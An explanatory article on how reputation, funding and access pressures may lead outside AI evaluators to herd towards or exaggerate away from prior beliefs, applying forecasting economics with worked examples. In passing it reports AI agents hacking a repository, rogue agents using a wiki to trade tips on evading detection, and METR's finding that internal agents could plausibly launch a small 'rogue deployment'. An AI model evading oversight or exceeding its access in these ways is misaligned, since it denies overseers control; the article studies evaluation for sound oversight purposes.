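# How reputation and other incentives can distort the reports of outside AI evaluators, and how to counter them

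## What outside AI evaluators do, and what it means to shade a report

An outside AI evaluator is an organisation that tests the models of an AI company (the developer), or reviews how the company handles safety, and reports what it finds. Customers, lawmakers and the public depend on evaluators because much of what they would want to know about the strongest models is internal to developers. But evaluators also need a good reputation, funding and, usually, the developer's permission to return. Any of these needs can lead an evaluator to publish findings that differ from what it believes. Most of the theory and measurement of this problem comes from economists' studies of economic forecasters, stock analysts, credit raters and pollution auditors.

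### The evaluators and their readers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains how Apollo would assess the danger of scheming, in which AI models covertly subvert their developers to pursue unintended goals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests of its own models for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by gaming the measure instead of doing the task). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture both work as evaluators for the developer Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

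Governments run evaluators too. Claims Journal (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models before release. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5, CAISI tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that the UK's AI Security Institute tested similar areas and tried to break through the safeguards. No outside evaluator had continuous access for more than three weeks.

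An institute can take part in a government exercise without being an independent evaluator. For a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no documented case of Kenya running a model itself.

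The reports have several kinds of readers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to verify that promised safeguards exist. Lawmakers have also started to build on evaluators' work. From January 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time.

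### What evaluators produce

The simplest product is a capability test. The evaluator gives a model tasks and records which ones it completes, often noting how long each would take a skilled person. In one benchmark in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents have to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and current agents finish jobs that would take people weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

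A second kind of work is reviewing a document the developer wrote. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models pose little danger of particular kinds, and METR checks the argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR objected to a staff survey the argument relied on because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of public reports of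 the model automating any key domain.

The review of the August edition was less comfortable for the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

Evaluators also inspect what a developer does day to day. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. As part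 of the same work, a METR researcher spent time inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents.

### Why the question became pressing in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent access to the company, equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the events surrounding the pledge. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked the open-source repository Hugging Face. Researchers later found that rogue agents had earlier made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to trade tips on evading detection. An Anthropic researcher had also just publicly resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's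 lives. Sam Altman pledged the same access at OpenAI on the same day as Amodei, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and by mid-November both companies had begun pilots.

An embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside a developer with access to internal systems, can learn far more than an outsider with a test account. But few others can check its conclusions, and the developer controls its access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter backed by more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, appeared six days after the pledges. It asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, and asks evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on what they find.

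### Prior, signal and honest report

Suppose an evaluator must publish a single risk score for a new model, with higher scores meaning more danger. Before it reports, informed people expect a score of 0. This expectation is the prior. The evaluator's private tests give a reading of 2, which is its signal. The signal is informative but noisy, because any set of tests samples only some of what a model can do.

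It would be a mistake to publish the 2. Part of the distance between 0 and 2 is probably noise, and the people who expected 0 had reasons. How far the evaluator should move depends on the precision of each source, which is one divided by its variance. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, work this out for economic forecasters. The true state x follows a normal distribution around the prior μ with precision ν, and the signal s follows a normal distribution around x with precision τ. Given the signal, the most probable value of x is the one that minimises

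ν(x − μ)² + τ(x − s)²

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives the honest report f:

f = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν)

This is an average of the signal and the prior, weighted by their precisions. With normal distributions it is also the expected value of x given the signal, so no other report has a smaller expected squared error. In the example, μ is 0, s is 2 and the two precisions are equal, so the honest report is 1. It would be 1.5 if the tests were three times as precise as the prior, and 0.5 if they were a third as precise.

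An evaluator shades when it publishes something other than its honest report for its own benefit. If it publishes 0.4 to stay near the prior, or near what others have said, it is herding. If it publishes 1.7, or even the raw 2 that the tests showed, to stand apart from them, it is exaggerating.

Neither habit always favors the developer. Herding from a signal of 2 makes the model look safer than the evaluator thinks it is. If the signal were −2, the honest report would be −1, but a herding evaluator would publish something closer to 0, making the model look more dangerous than the evaluator thinks it is. Someone who checks only for leniency will miss this second case.

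Few real reports can be reduced to one number, so the number in the example stands for everything an evaluator can shade. An evaluator can shade a report through its choice of adjective, through the order of its findings, or by leaving an awkward test for a later paper. "Plausible that they had crossed" and "possible that they had crossed" would count as different scores.

Many misleading reports involve no shading. If the model's true score is 0, the honest report of 1 is off by a full point because the evaluator drew an unlucky signal. An incompetent evaluator may run its tests badly and get a signal worth very little, or it may mistake a crude signal for a precise one and publish 1 where the formula gives 0.5. Those problems call for better methods rather than a different source of funds. Errors or spin by the developer are not shading by the evaluator either. Anthropic's report counted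 a missing survey response as a negative one, whether by a slip or wishful counting, and METR pointed it out. Similarly, a developer may quote only the reassuring half of an evaluator's balanced review.

An evaluator can shade a report without meaning to. For example, it might get a signal of 2, find reasons to distrust its own tests, and sincerely publish 0.6. If the convenience of a lower number influenced its judgment, this is shading under the definition above, which depends on what caused the change, not on intent. From outside, it can look just like honest caution.

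### What the evaluator stands to gain or lose

A reader judging a report can start by listing the reports the evaluator might have published (0, 1 and 2 in the example) and asking how each would have affected the evaluator. Someone designing an evaluation can do the same in advance. There are seven effects to consider.

- Evaluators trade on being thought well informed. Marinovic and colleagues point out that a forecaster who departs from the consensus and turns out wrong can expect bad publicity, so the 2 carries a risk to the evaluator's standing as an expert that the 0 does not.
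- Attention goes disproportionately to whoever stands out and turns out right. Evaluators do keep track of it: METR listed a New York Times profile in its progress report to supporters.
- A name for impartiality takes years to build, and METR calls accurate and impartial assessment its highest priority. An evaluator whose scores always please the developer looks captured, and one whose scores never do looks like a campaigner, so it may care how today's number sits beside its earlier ones.
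- Future access is usually in the developer's gift. Adan and colleagues relay the argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise it, even when nobody censors them.
- Money can come from the developer, as when Anthropic pays Accenture while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better, a concession Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports. METR takes donations and no funding from AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free model access from them.
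- Jobs matter to the individuals who write the report, some of whom may hope to work for the developer later or may have worked there before. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.
- Most nonprofit evaluators exist for the sake of a mission. METR's is to publish evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, and staff who think the public too relaxed may feel that a 2 would do more good than a 1. The same mission can also argue for a softer report, if a softer report keeps the evaluator in the building.

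The weights vary widely between evaluators. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's federal innovation department, attributes differences in what evaluators disclose to their differing positions and interests. A consultancy may hope for more business from the developer. A nonprofit has donors with views about AI. A government institute doesn't need a fee, but it answers to an administration. CAISI, for example, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements with it to fit the priorities of President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal.

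METR's review of the February risk report accepted the section's conclusion but rejected the support for it. Endorsing the whole section would have pleased Anthropic but made METR somewhat less credible to sceptics. Rejecting the conclusion would have drawn headlines and put METR at odds with the public evidence. METR's verdict protects its reputation for both expertise and independence, but it may also simply have been honest. In the terms of the formula, METR had a weak signal from the developer's survey and stronger information from elsewhere. An honest evaluator in that position ends up near the prior, and so does one that herds, so readers can almost never tell the two apart from a single report.

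### How much direct evidence there is

None of the cases above shows that an AI evaluator published something other than what it believed. The evidence from AI evaluation so far concerns motive and opportunity. Adan and colleagues, for instance, coded who controlled the design and resources of twelve African evaluation projects and three international exercises. Readers can use that coding to judge how exposed an evaluator is to pressure, but not how the pressure affected any finding.

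Evaluators' own disclosures are better evidence of whether a report was shaded. Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review of another section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Their statement is some evidence, since Anthropic staff could contradict it if it were false. But it covers only what happened after Anthropic saw the draft. It would still be true if the reviewers had softened a sentence beforehand because they knew who would read it.

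The lack of a proven case is weak reassurance, because outsiders would struggle to find one. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether an evaluator softened or withheld negative findings. Deep access can make this worse. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore see the conclusions but very little of the evidence, and can't check whether the evidence supports them.

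Forecasters and stock analysts are easier to check than AI evaluators, because anyone can compare their predictions with the inflation figure or the company's earnings once these are published. There may never be a comparable outcome against which to check an AI model's risk score. Estimates of how much shading occurs therefore have to come from other fields, and the direction of an effect is more likely than its size to hold for AI evaluators.

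## Work out how an evaluator who wants to look skilled will report

Economic theory suggests that an evaluator who wants a reputation for skill can sometimes gain by reporting something other than its best estimate. Readers judge an expert partly by working out what evidence the expert must have had, and the expert can influence their guess by changing the report. This incentive usually pulls the report towards what people already believe.

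### Copying an earlier verdict

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue that managers imitate each other's investments and ignore good private information because they care about their standing in the job market. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. The same set-up fits two evaluators who take turns declaring an AI model safe or dangerous. The truth later comes out, and readers revise their opinion of each evaluator.

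The result assumes that smart experts all observe part of the same truth, while dumb ones observe unrelated noise (Moreno de Barreda 2011, in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*). Two good evaluators therefore get the same test result, even if it is wrong because the best available methods all miss the same danger.

Some numbers help here. Suppose half of all evaluators are good. A good one's tests point to the truth 80% of the time and a poor one's 50% of the time, and the public thinks safe and dangerous equally likely. The first evaluator declares the AI model safe, as its tests showed. The second evaluator's tests indicate danger. If readers take both verdicts as sincere, the formulas in Moreno de Barreda's slides give the probability they will assign to the second evaluator being good, starting from 50%:

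| Second evaluator's verdict | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Disagrees with the first | 53% | 13% |

The second evaluator's reputation suffers severely if it alone is wrong, but hardly at all if the first evaluator makes the same mistake, since the same thing could easily have misled two skilled evaluators. Being right alone also does little for its reputation, because a disagreement means that at least one of the two evaluators is unskilled, and readers can't be sure which.

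The second evaluator doesn't know whose tests to trust either. Its own tests showed danger and the first evaluator reported safety, so it thinks the AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it reports danger, it can expect readers to put its chance of being good at 33%, the average of 53% and 13%. If it copies the first evaluator, it can expect about 56%. So it reports that the model is safe, as it would have if its tests had shown safety. Readers who understand this learn nothing from the second report, so they keep the second evaluator's chance of being good at 50%. That is still higher than the 33% it could expect if it reported danger.

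Agreement between good experts matters less than Scharfstein and Stein thought. If good evaluators' errors are independent and the public is evenly split, the second evaluator has no reason to prefer either verdict. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this tie depends on the even split. Suppose the public thinks it 55% likely that the AI model is safe. If the first evaluator says "safe" and the second gets the opposite test result, the two cancel out and the likelihood stays at 55%. "Safe" is then more likely to be right, so the second evaluator says "safe" despite their own result. In a long enough line of evaluators, each with independent evidence, copying is certain to start eventually.

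This last kind of copying may not be dishonest. The second evaluator thinks the AI model is probably safe, and an evaluator with no interest in its reputation might give the same yes-or-no verdict. Economists call it statistical herding when people copy earlier choices because those choices carry information. But the verdict hides a 45% chance that the model is dangerous, which readers would want to know about if they think a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm. Ottaviani and Sørensen similarly point out that a manager may follow a predecessor into a project that loses money on average, which investors would have refused if they had seen the evidence themselves.

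### Shading with nobody to copy

An evaluator that reports first, or alone, faces a similar temptation. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert whose only stake in a report is what readers conclude about the expert's ability. Readers compare the report with the truth, which they learn later. The main result is that such an expert will almost never reveal everything it knows.

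Their simplest case is a yes-or-no verdict. With the numbers used above, a lone evaluator reports what its tests show only if the public puts the chance of danger between 35% and 65%. If the public puts it at 10%, a bad test result raises the evaluator's own estimate to about 17%. "Safe" is still far more likely to turn out right, so the evaluator says "safe", and readers don't learn that its estimate rose.

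A numerical score could in principle convey that rise, but *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that experts shade scores too. The paper uses normal distributions, as in the running example, where the prior is 0, the signal is 2, the two are equally precise, and the honest report is 1. It assumes that neither the expert nor the readers know how talented the expert is, and that a signal close to the truth is a sign of talent. Readers can't see the signal, so they must infer it from the report.

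1. Readers assume that the report f is honest, so f = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν). They solve this for the signal and get s = [(τ + ν)f − νμ] / τ. In the example this is simply s = 2f, so from a report of 1 they infer a signal of 2.
2. The evaluator doesn't expect the truth to be 2. It expects 1, because part of its signal is probably noise. If it reports honestly, readers will credit it with a signal that it expects to look a full point too high.
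3. If readers infer some signal ŝ, the expected squared distance between ŝ and the truth is (ŝ − E[x|s])² + 1/(τ + ν), where E[x|s] is the evaluator's best estimate of the truth. The distance is smallest when ŝ equals that best estimate, so the evaluator wants readers to infer a signal of 1.
4. Readers double whatever they see. To make them infer 1, the evaluator publishes 0.5.

For any prior and signal, the shaded report d is

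d = [τ/(τ + ν)]² s + (1 − [τ/(τ + ν)]²) μ

The formula for the honest report is the same but without the squares. An evaluator who wants to look skilled therefore discounts its signal for noise twice, while an honest evaluator does so only once. If both precisions equal 1, the expected squared distance between the inferred signal and the truth is 1.5 after an honest report and 0.5 after a shaded one.

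The second discount removes a larger share of the report when the tests are weak. If the tests are three times as precise as the prior, the evaluator publishes about 1.13 instead of the honest 1.5, a quarter less. If they are a third as precise, it publishes about 0.13 instead of the honest 0.5, three quarters less. Shading disappears only if the tests are perfect or there is no prior to shade towards.

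The 0.5 is a worse estimate than the 1, and readers who only measured how far each report was from the truth would favor the honest evaluator. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an expert would report honestly if readers could commit in advance to judging reports this way. Shading makes an evaluator look more skilled because readers use the report to infer the evidence behind it, which is a sensible way to find out who is talented.

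### When readers expect the shading

Readers who know about this trick will multiply the report by four instead of two, so they can recover the signal of 2 from a report of 0.5. But then the evaluator would rather publish 0.25, which readers would turn into 1. If readers learn to multiply by eight, the evaluator will publish 0.125. Each correction gives the evaluator a reason to move the report closer to the prior, so no rule for recovering the exact signal can last.

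A vaguer report can be stable. In the simplest stable arrangement that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, the expert has only two messages, "higher than expected" and "lower than expected". After either message, readers move their estimate away from the prior by √(2τ / [πν(ν + τ)]), which is about 0.56 if both precisions, ν and τ, are 1. They move it up by the same amount whether the signal was 0.1 or 4.

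The two-message report is unbiased but loses information. When the evaluator says "higher", the truth averages 0.56, so someone comparing past reports with outcomes would find no lean in either direction. Before any report, readers' expected squared error in the example is 1. An honest score would reduce it to 0.5, but the two-message report reduces it only to 0.68, losing more than a third of the benefit of the tests. Ottaviani and Sørensen note the irony that the wish to be thought a good forecaster makes for bad forecasts. Another stable outcome is that the messages mean nothing and readers ignore them.

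Reports to real audiences can still be biased. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect reports to lean towards the prior if readers aren't fully rational, or if the expert also cares about being accurate. Both conditions plausibly hold in AI evaluation, since journalists may take a headline finding at face value and most evaluators presumably want to be right. So it is reasonable to look for both numbers shaded towards the prior and vague wording.

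Vague wording alone is weak evidence of distortion. An evaluator may call a risk "low" because its data don't support a more precise estimate. It would be more telling if staff had written down a probability or range internally and the published report replaced it with an adjective.

### Experts who know how good they are

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows no more about its own ability than its readers do. That seems fair for a new organisation, but less so for one that has been checking its methods for years. Experts who know that their information is good have a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed experts have opinions that range further from the prior, which makes a bold report look like a sign of talent. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that experts who want to look accurate will be too cautious if they don't know their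 ability and will exaggerate if they know it well enough.

*Reputational cheap talk* adds that the direction of the distortion depends on what readers think the report is. If they think it is the expert's raw evidence, even an expert who knows its own ability shades the report towards the prior, though abler experts do so less. If they think it is the expert's considered estimate, the expert exaggerates. AI evaluators often publish both in one document, with test results in the body and an overall judgment at the top, so a confident evaluator has more reason to exaggerate in the summary than in the results.

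### What happened to stock analysts and economists

If reputation drives herding, people who have yet to establish one should herd most. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) tested this by comparing analysts' forecasts of company earnings with what happened to their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts behaved as if they knew this, staying closer to the consensus, publishing early less often, and revising their forecasts more often.

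Analysts could behave this way even if they report honestly. An analyst who publishes late has already seen other people's forecasts, and should end up closer to them. An analyst with weaker private information should give more weight to the prior. If brokerages dismiss bad analysts early, the experienced ones who remain are better informed, so their honest forecasts will lie further from the consensus.

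The firings are harder to explain by differences in information, which give an employer no reason to punish distance from the consensus on top of inaccuracy. Perhaps employers were punishing pessimism. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make good career moves. For stocks that an analyst's own firm had underwritten, these moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy. If forecasts below the consensus account for most of the penalty for boldness, then some of the apparent fear of standing out is really fear of annoying clients. AI evaluators may have both fears, which need different remedies.

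In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (1995; final version 2002) studied economists instead, using *Business Week*'s annual survey of forecasts for American economic growth. As forecasters grew older and more established, their predictions moved further from the consensus and became significantly less accurate. Lamont took this as a sign that reputation was influencing the forecasts.

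The simplest version of that story doesn't easily explain the loss of accuracy. If young forecasters herd out of fear and older ones stop being afraid, the older ones should report honestly and so be more accurate. For their forecasts to get worse, they must have started exaggerating or lost some of their skill. They may have been signalling a talent they knew they had, or seeking publicity. They may equally have become overconfident or stuck with old methods, which has nothing to do with reputation. Earlier publication probably isn't the cause. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, Hong and colleagues blamed it for the lower accuracy of older stock analysts, but *Business Week* surveyed its economists together at the end of each year.

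Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on forecasts collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and also got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark thought that a difference in the surveys' methods could explain both results. The Philadelphia survey doesn't reveal who made which forecast, but this would do little to stop economists posturing if forecasters give the survey the same numbers they sell to clients, as the economists Keane and Runkle say in a passage quoted by Ottaviani and Sørensen.

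Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified stock analysts' earnings forecasts as bold or herding. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, worked for a large brokerage or had more experience, and less likely if they followed many industries. The bold forecasts were more accurate, and Clement and Tse concluded that they reflected more of the analysts' private information. These findings fit the theory of reputation, but they would also fit if all analysts were honest and the good ones simply knew more.

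These comparisons show that some experts stay closer to the consensus than others, but not that the typical expert herds. The cautious ones might merely exaggerate less. Chen and Jiang (2006), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average put too much weight on their private information, which is the opposite of herding. There is fairly good evidence that inexperienced analysts have more to fear from standing out, but only weak evidence that fear of looking unskilled makes experts as a whole too cautious.

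### Which AI evaluators would herd most

When the theory is applied to AI, the prior will often be the developer's own risk report, since reviewers such as METR read that report before writing theirs and the public may have read it too. Shading would then give extra influence to a developer that publishes first and sounds confident. Suppose informed people would have expected a score of 1 without the developer's report, and the report persuades them to expect 0. With a signal of 2 that is as precise as the prior, an honest evaluator's score falls by 0.5, from 1.5 to 1, while a shading evaluator's score falls by 0.75, from 1.25 to 0.5.

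The prior can also be an earlier evaluator's verdict. If a second evaluator reads the first one's conclusions before settling its own, two matching verdicts are weaker evidence than two independent ones, because the second evaluator may have copied the first. Requiring the second evaluator to commit to its conclusions before it sees the first report prevents this.

The theory and the studies of analysts point to much the same kinds of evaluator as the most likely to herd:

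- New evaluators don't yet know how good their methods are, and neither do their readers. One conspicuous mistake could define them.
- Small evaluators may have time for only a few tests. Weak tests justify an honest pull towards the prior, and the second discount then removes most of what is left.
- Little-known evaluators resemble the analysts at small brokerages, who were less often bold. They have no record of good work to set against a miss.
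- Evaluators that cover many risks thinly resemble the analysts who followed many industries. An organisation with one biologist and a dozen security specialists has more reason to follow the crowd on biology.

Assessing catastrophic risk from AI may also encourage herding, because it involves great uncertainty and looking far ahead. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which forecasters herded more under each of these conditions. New evaluators will probably also publish after established ones, as inexperienced analysts did, and anyone can check this from publication dates. All this applies to evaluators who mainly worry about looking incompetent, whereas a new organisation desperate for attention may do the opposite.

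### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference from the theory is that nobody may ever find out how dangerous an AI model was. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk was 1% or 5%. In the theory, the prospect of the truth coming out stops the expert from simply repeating the prior. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if the truth never emerged, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always report the prior, to hide the noise in their information.

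When nobody can yet tell whether a report is right, people will often judge it against prevailing opinion. Brandenburger and Polak (1996) studied managers who care about today's share price, which investors set before anyone knows whether a decision was right. Such managers may do what the market already thinks best, even when their own better information favors something else, and this can happen however many well-informed firms face the same choice. An evaluator whose reputation depends on what other specialists currently think is in a similar position, so adding more evaluators wouldn't necessarily help.

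Other theorists reach a different answer for unobserved outcomes. As Ottaviani and Sørensen explain, Prendergast and Stole (1996) modelled managers who know their own ability and repeatedly make decisions about an unchanging situation that the market never sees. Young managers overreact to new information to show how much they know, and older ones cling to their earlier decisions. If evaluators who return to the same developer every few months behave like these managers, new evaluators will be too bold and established ones too stubborn. This is nearly the opposite of the list above, and there is no evidence yet from AI evaluation to settle which is right.

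Some claims about AI get tested. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are hard to break, outsiders can try to break them the day the model comes out. If it reports that the model can't complete some long programming task, a customer may soon prove it wrong. The theory's ordinary predictions apply best to claims like these and worst to claims about whether a model would covertly pursue its own goals, where a reassuring result might mean only that the model behaved well under test.

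A catastrophe would ruin the reputation of an evaluator that had called the risk low, but one that had called it high could survive years without a catastrophe by saying that the developer had taken precautions or that the danger was still to come. This asymmetry pushes a cautious evaluator towards reporting a high risk, whatever the prior, though perhaps only weakly if the evaluator thinks a catastrophe very unlikely.

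The excuse that precautions prevented the harm could be true. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome and that the forecaster doesn't care what people do with it. But an evaluator's warning may lead the developer to delay a release or strengthen its safeguards, as most evaluators hope it will, and a correct warning can then look like a false alarm.

AI evaluators also have less room to shade their reports than the expert in the theory, who publishes a bare number that nobody can check. An evaluator can publish its tasks, its methods and transcripts of what the model did, so readers can judge the quality of the tests directly. Each redaction weakens that protection, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment left readers much closer to the position of readers in the theory.

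Finally, all readers have the same prior in the theory, but readers of AI evaluations have different ones. Suppose investors expect a risk score of 0, safety researchers expect 3, and the evaluator's signal is 2. An evaluator trying to impress the investors would publish 0.5. One trying to impress the safety researchers would publish 2.75, whereas an honest report starting from their prior would be 2.5. Both evaluators are herding, so anyone checking a report for herding has to ask whose good opinion the evaluator most needs.

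## Work out how evaluators who compete for attention will report

Evaluators who want to look skilled usually shift their reports towards the prior. Competition for attention has the opposite effect, because an evaluator gets little credit for repeating what everyone else says, even when it is right.

### A contest with a single prize

Ottaviani and Sørensen also studied a forecasting contest in which the forecaster closest to the truth wins everything. The *Wall Street Journal* runs one for economists and usually rewards the most accurate forecaster with an article. Such rankings may matter because the public has limited attention and can remember who came first more easily than how far off everybody was.

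Suppose many evaluators test the same AI model and publish their risk scores at the same time. The true risk then becomes known, and the evaluators who got it right share the publicity. As before, the prior is 0 and each evaluator's tests are as precise as the prior.

An evaluator with a signal of 2 has the best chance of being right if it publishes its honest report of 1. But its rivals all give some weight to the prior, so their scores bunch around 0, and fewer of them will be right the further the truth lies from 0. The evaluator therefore exaggerates, because publishing slightly more than 1 reduces the number of likely co-winners and barely lowers its chance of being right, since the probabilities are almost flat around their peak.

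How far it goes depends on what its rivals do:

1. Suppose every rival multiplies its signal by some weight C. The evaluator's expected reward for publishing c is the chance that the truth is c, divided by the density of rivals who will also say c if the truth is c.
2. The evaluator's beliefs about the truth are centred on its honest report f, with precision τ + ν. If the truth is c, its rivals' scores are centred on Cc, with precision τ/C². Taking logarithms and dropping constants, the best c is the one that minimises (τ + ν)(c − f)² − τ[(1 − C)/C]²c². The first part penalises distance from the honest report, and the second rewards distance from the prior.
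3. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = τs / (τ + ν − τ[(1 − C)/C]²).
4. In a stable outcome the evaluator does what its rivals do, so c = Cs. Substituting this and simplifying leaves

νC² + τC − τ = 0

If both precisions are 1, this becomes C² + C − 1 = 0, and C is about 0.62. An honest evaluator would use a weight of 0.5, so the contestant publishes about 1.24 when the honest evaluator would publish 1.

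Step 3 also explains why the exaggeration stops at 0.62, where no evaluator gains by changing its report. If all the rivals were honest, the evaluator would do best to publish its raw signal of 2. But if they all published their raw signals, their reports would no longer crowd around the prior, and the evaluator would do best to publish the honest report of 1.

The table gives the published score after a signal of 2. The column for looking skilled repeats the earlier figures, which assume that readers take the report at face value.

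| Precision of the tests | Wants to look skilled | Honest | Competes for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the prior's | 1.13 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Equal to the prior's | 0.5 | 1 | 1.24 |
| A third of the prior's | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

Weaker tests increase exaggeration relative to the honest report, just as they increase herding. With the weakest tests in the table, an evaluator can report a score of 0.13 or 0.87 from the same evidence, depending on what it wants from its readers.

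Exaggeration is easier to correct than herding for readers who know it is happening. They can divide 1.24 by 0.62 to recover the signal of 2, then work out the honest report, though few journalists will do this. The evaluator has no reason to change its score in response, because the prize goes to whoever is closest to the truth, whatever readers infer. For this reason, Marinovic and colleagues suggest that judging forecasters only against one another might produce more informative forecasts.

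The calculation assumes an unlimited number of contestants, but there are only a handful of serious AI evaluators. The contest is a version of Hotelling's location game, in which shops choose where to set up along a street. The outcome of that game depends heavily on the number of players. With two shops, both end up side by side in the middle, so two rival evaluators might not spread out either. Timing also matters. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that stock analysts who publish late overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information, as one would expect of contestants who can see what the others have forecast.

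### Economists who need publicity

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, reached a similar result without assuming that forecasters have private information. In their model, everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, and employers pay for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being right. If only publicity matters, the share of forecasters predicting each outcome matches its probability. When growth of 4% has a one-in-ten chance, a tenth of them predict it, though none thinks it likely. If some employers care more about accuracy, their forecasters make predictions near the middle of the range, and those seeking publicity make the extreme ones.

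To test this, Laster and colleagues analysed 1,197 year-ahead forecasts of American economic growth, made by 129 firms over two decades and published in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. They expected industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, to stay closest to the consensus, and independent forecasters, who need clients to have heard of them, to stray furthest. The results matched both predictions, with an average distance from the consensus of 0.37 percentage points for industrial corporations, 0.41 for banks, 0.43 for econometric modelling firms, 0.52 for securities firms and 0.82 for independents.

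The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus but less than 1% of the variation in direction, so the independents weren't consistently more optimistic or more pessimistic.

The independents were also the least accurate group. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy could have copied the consensus, which over the whole period beat all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare. But independents may sincerely have thought they knew better, and economists with unusual views may be more likely to leave a bank and set up alone. The study can't separate these explanations from a deliberate bid for publicity.

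### How common exaggeration is

Stock analysts seem to exaggerate even more. Zitzewitz (2001) measured how much analysts' earnings forecasts overstated their differences from the consensus and found an average factor of about 2.4. An analyst whose evidence justified a forecast one cent above the consensus would typically forecast 2.4 cents above it. The factor in the running example is 1.24. In the contest model, a factor of 2.4 would require an analyst's private information to be about a sixth as precise as what everyone already knows, which isn't absurd for a company that dozens of people follow.

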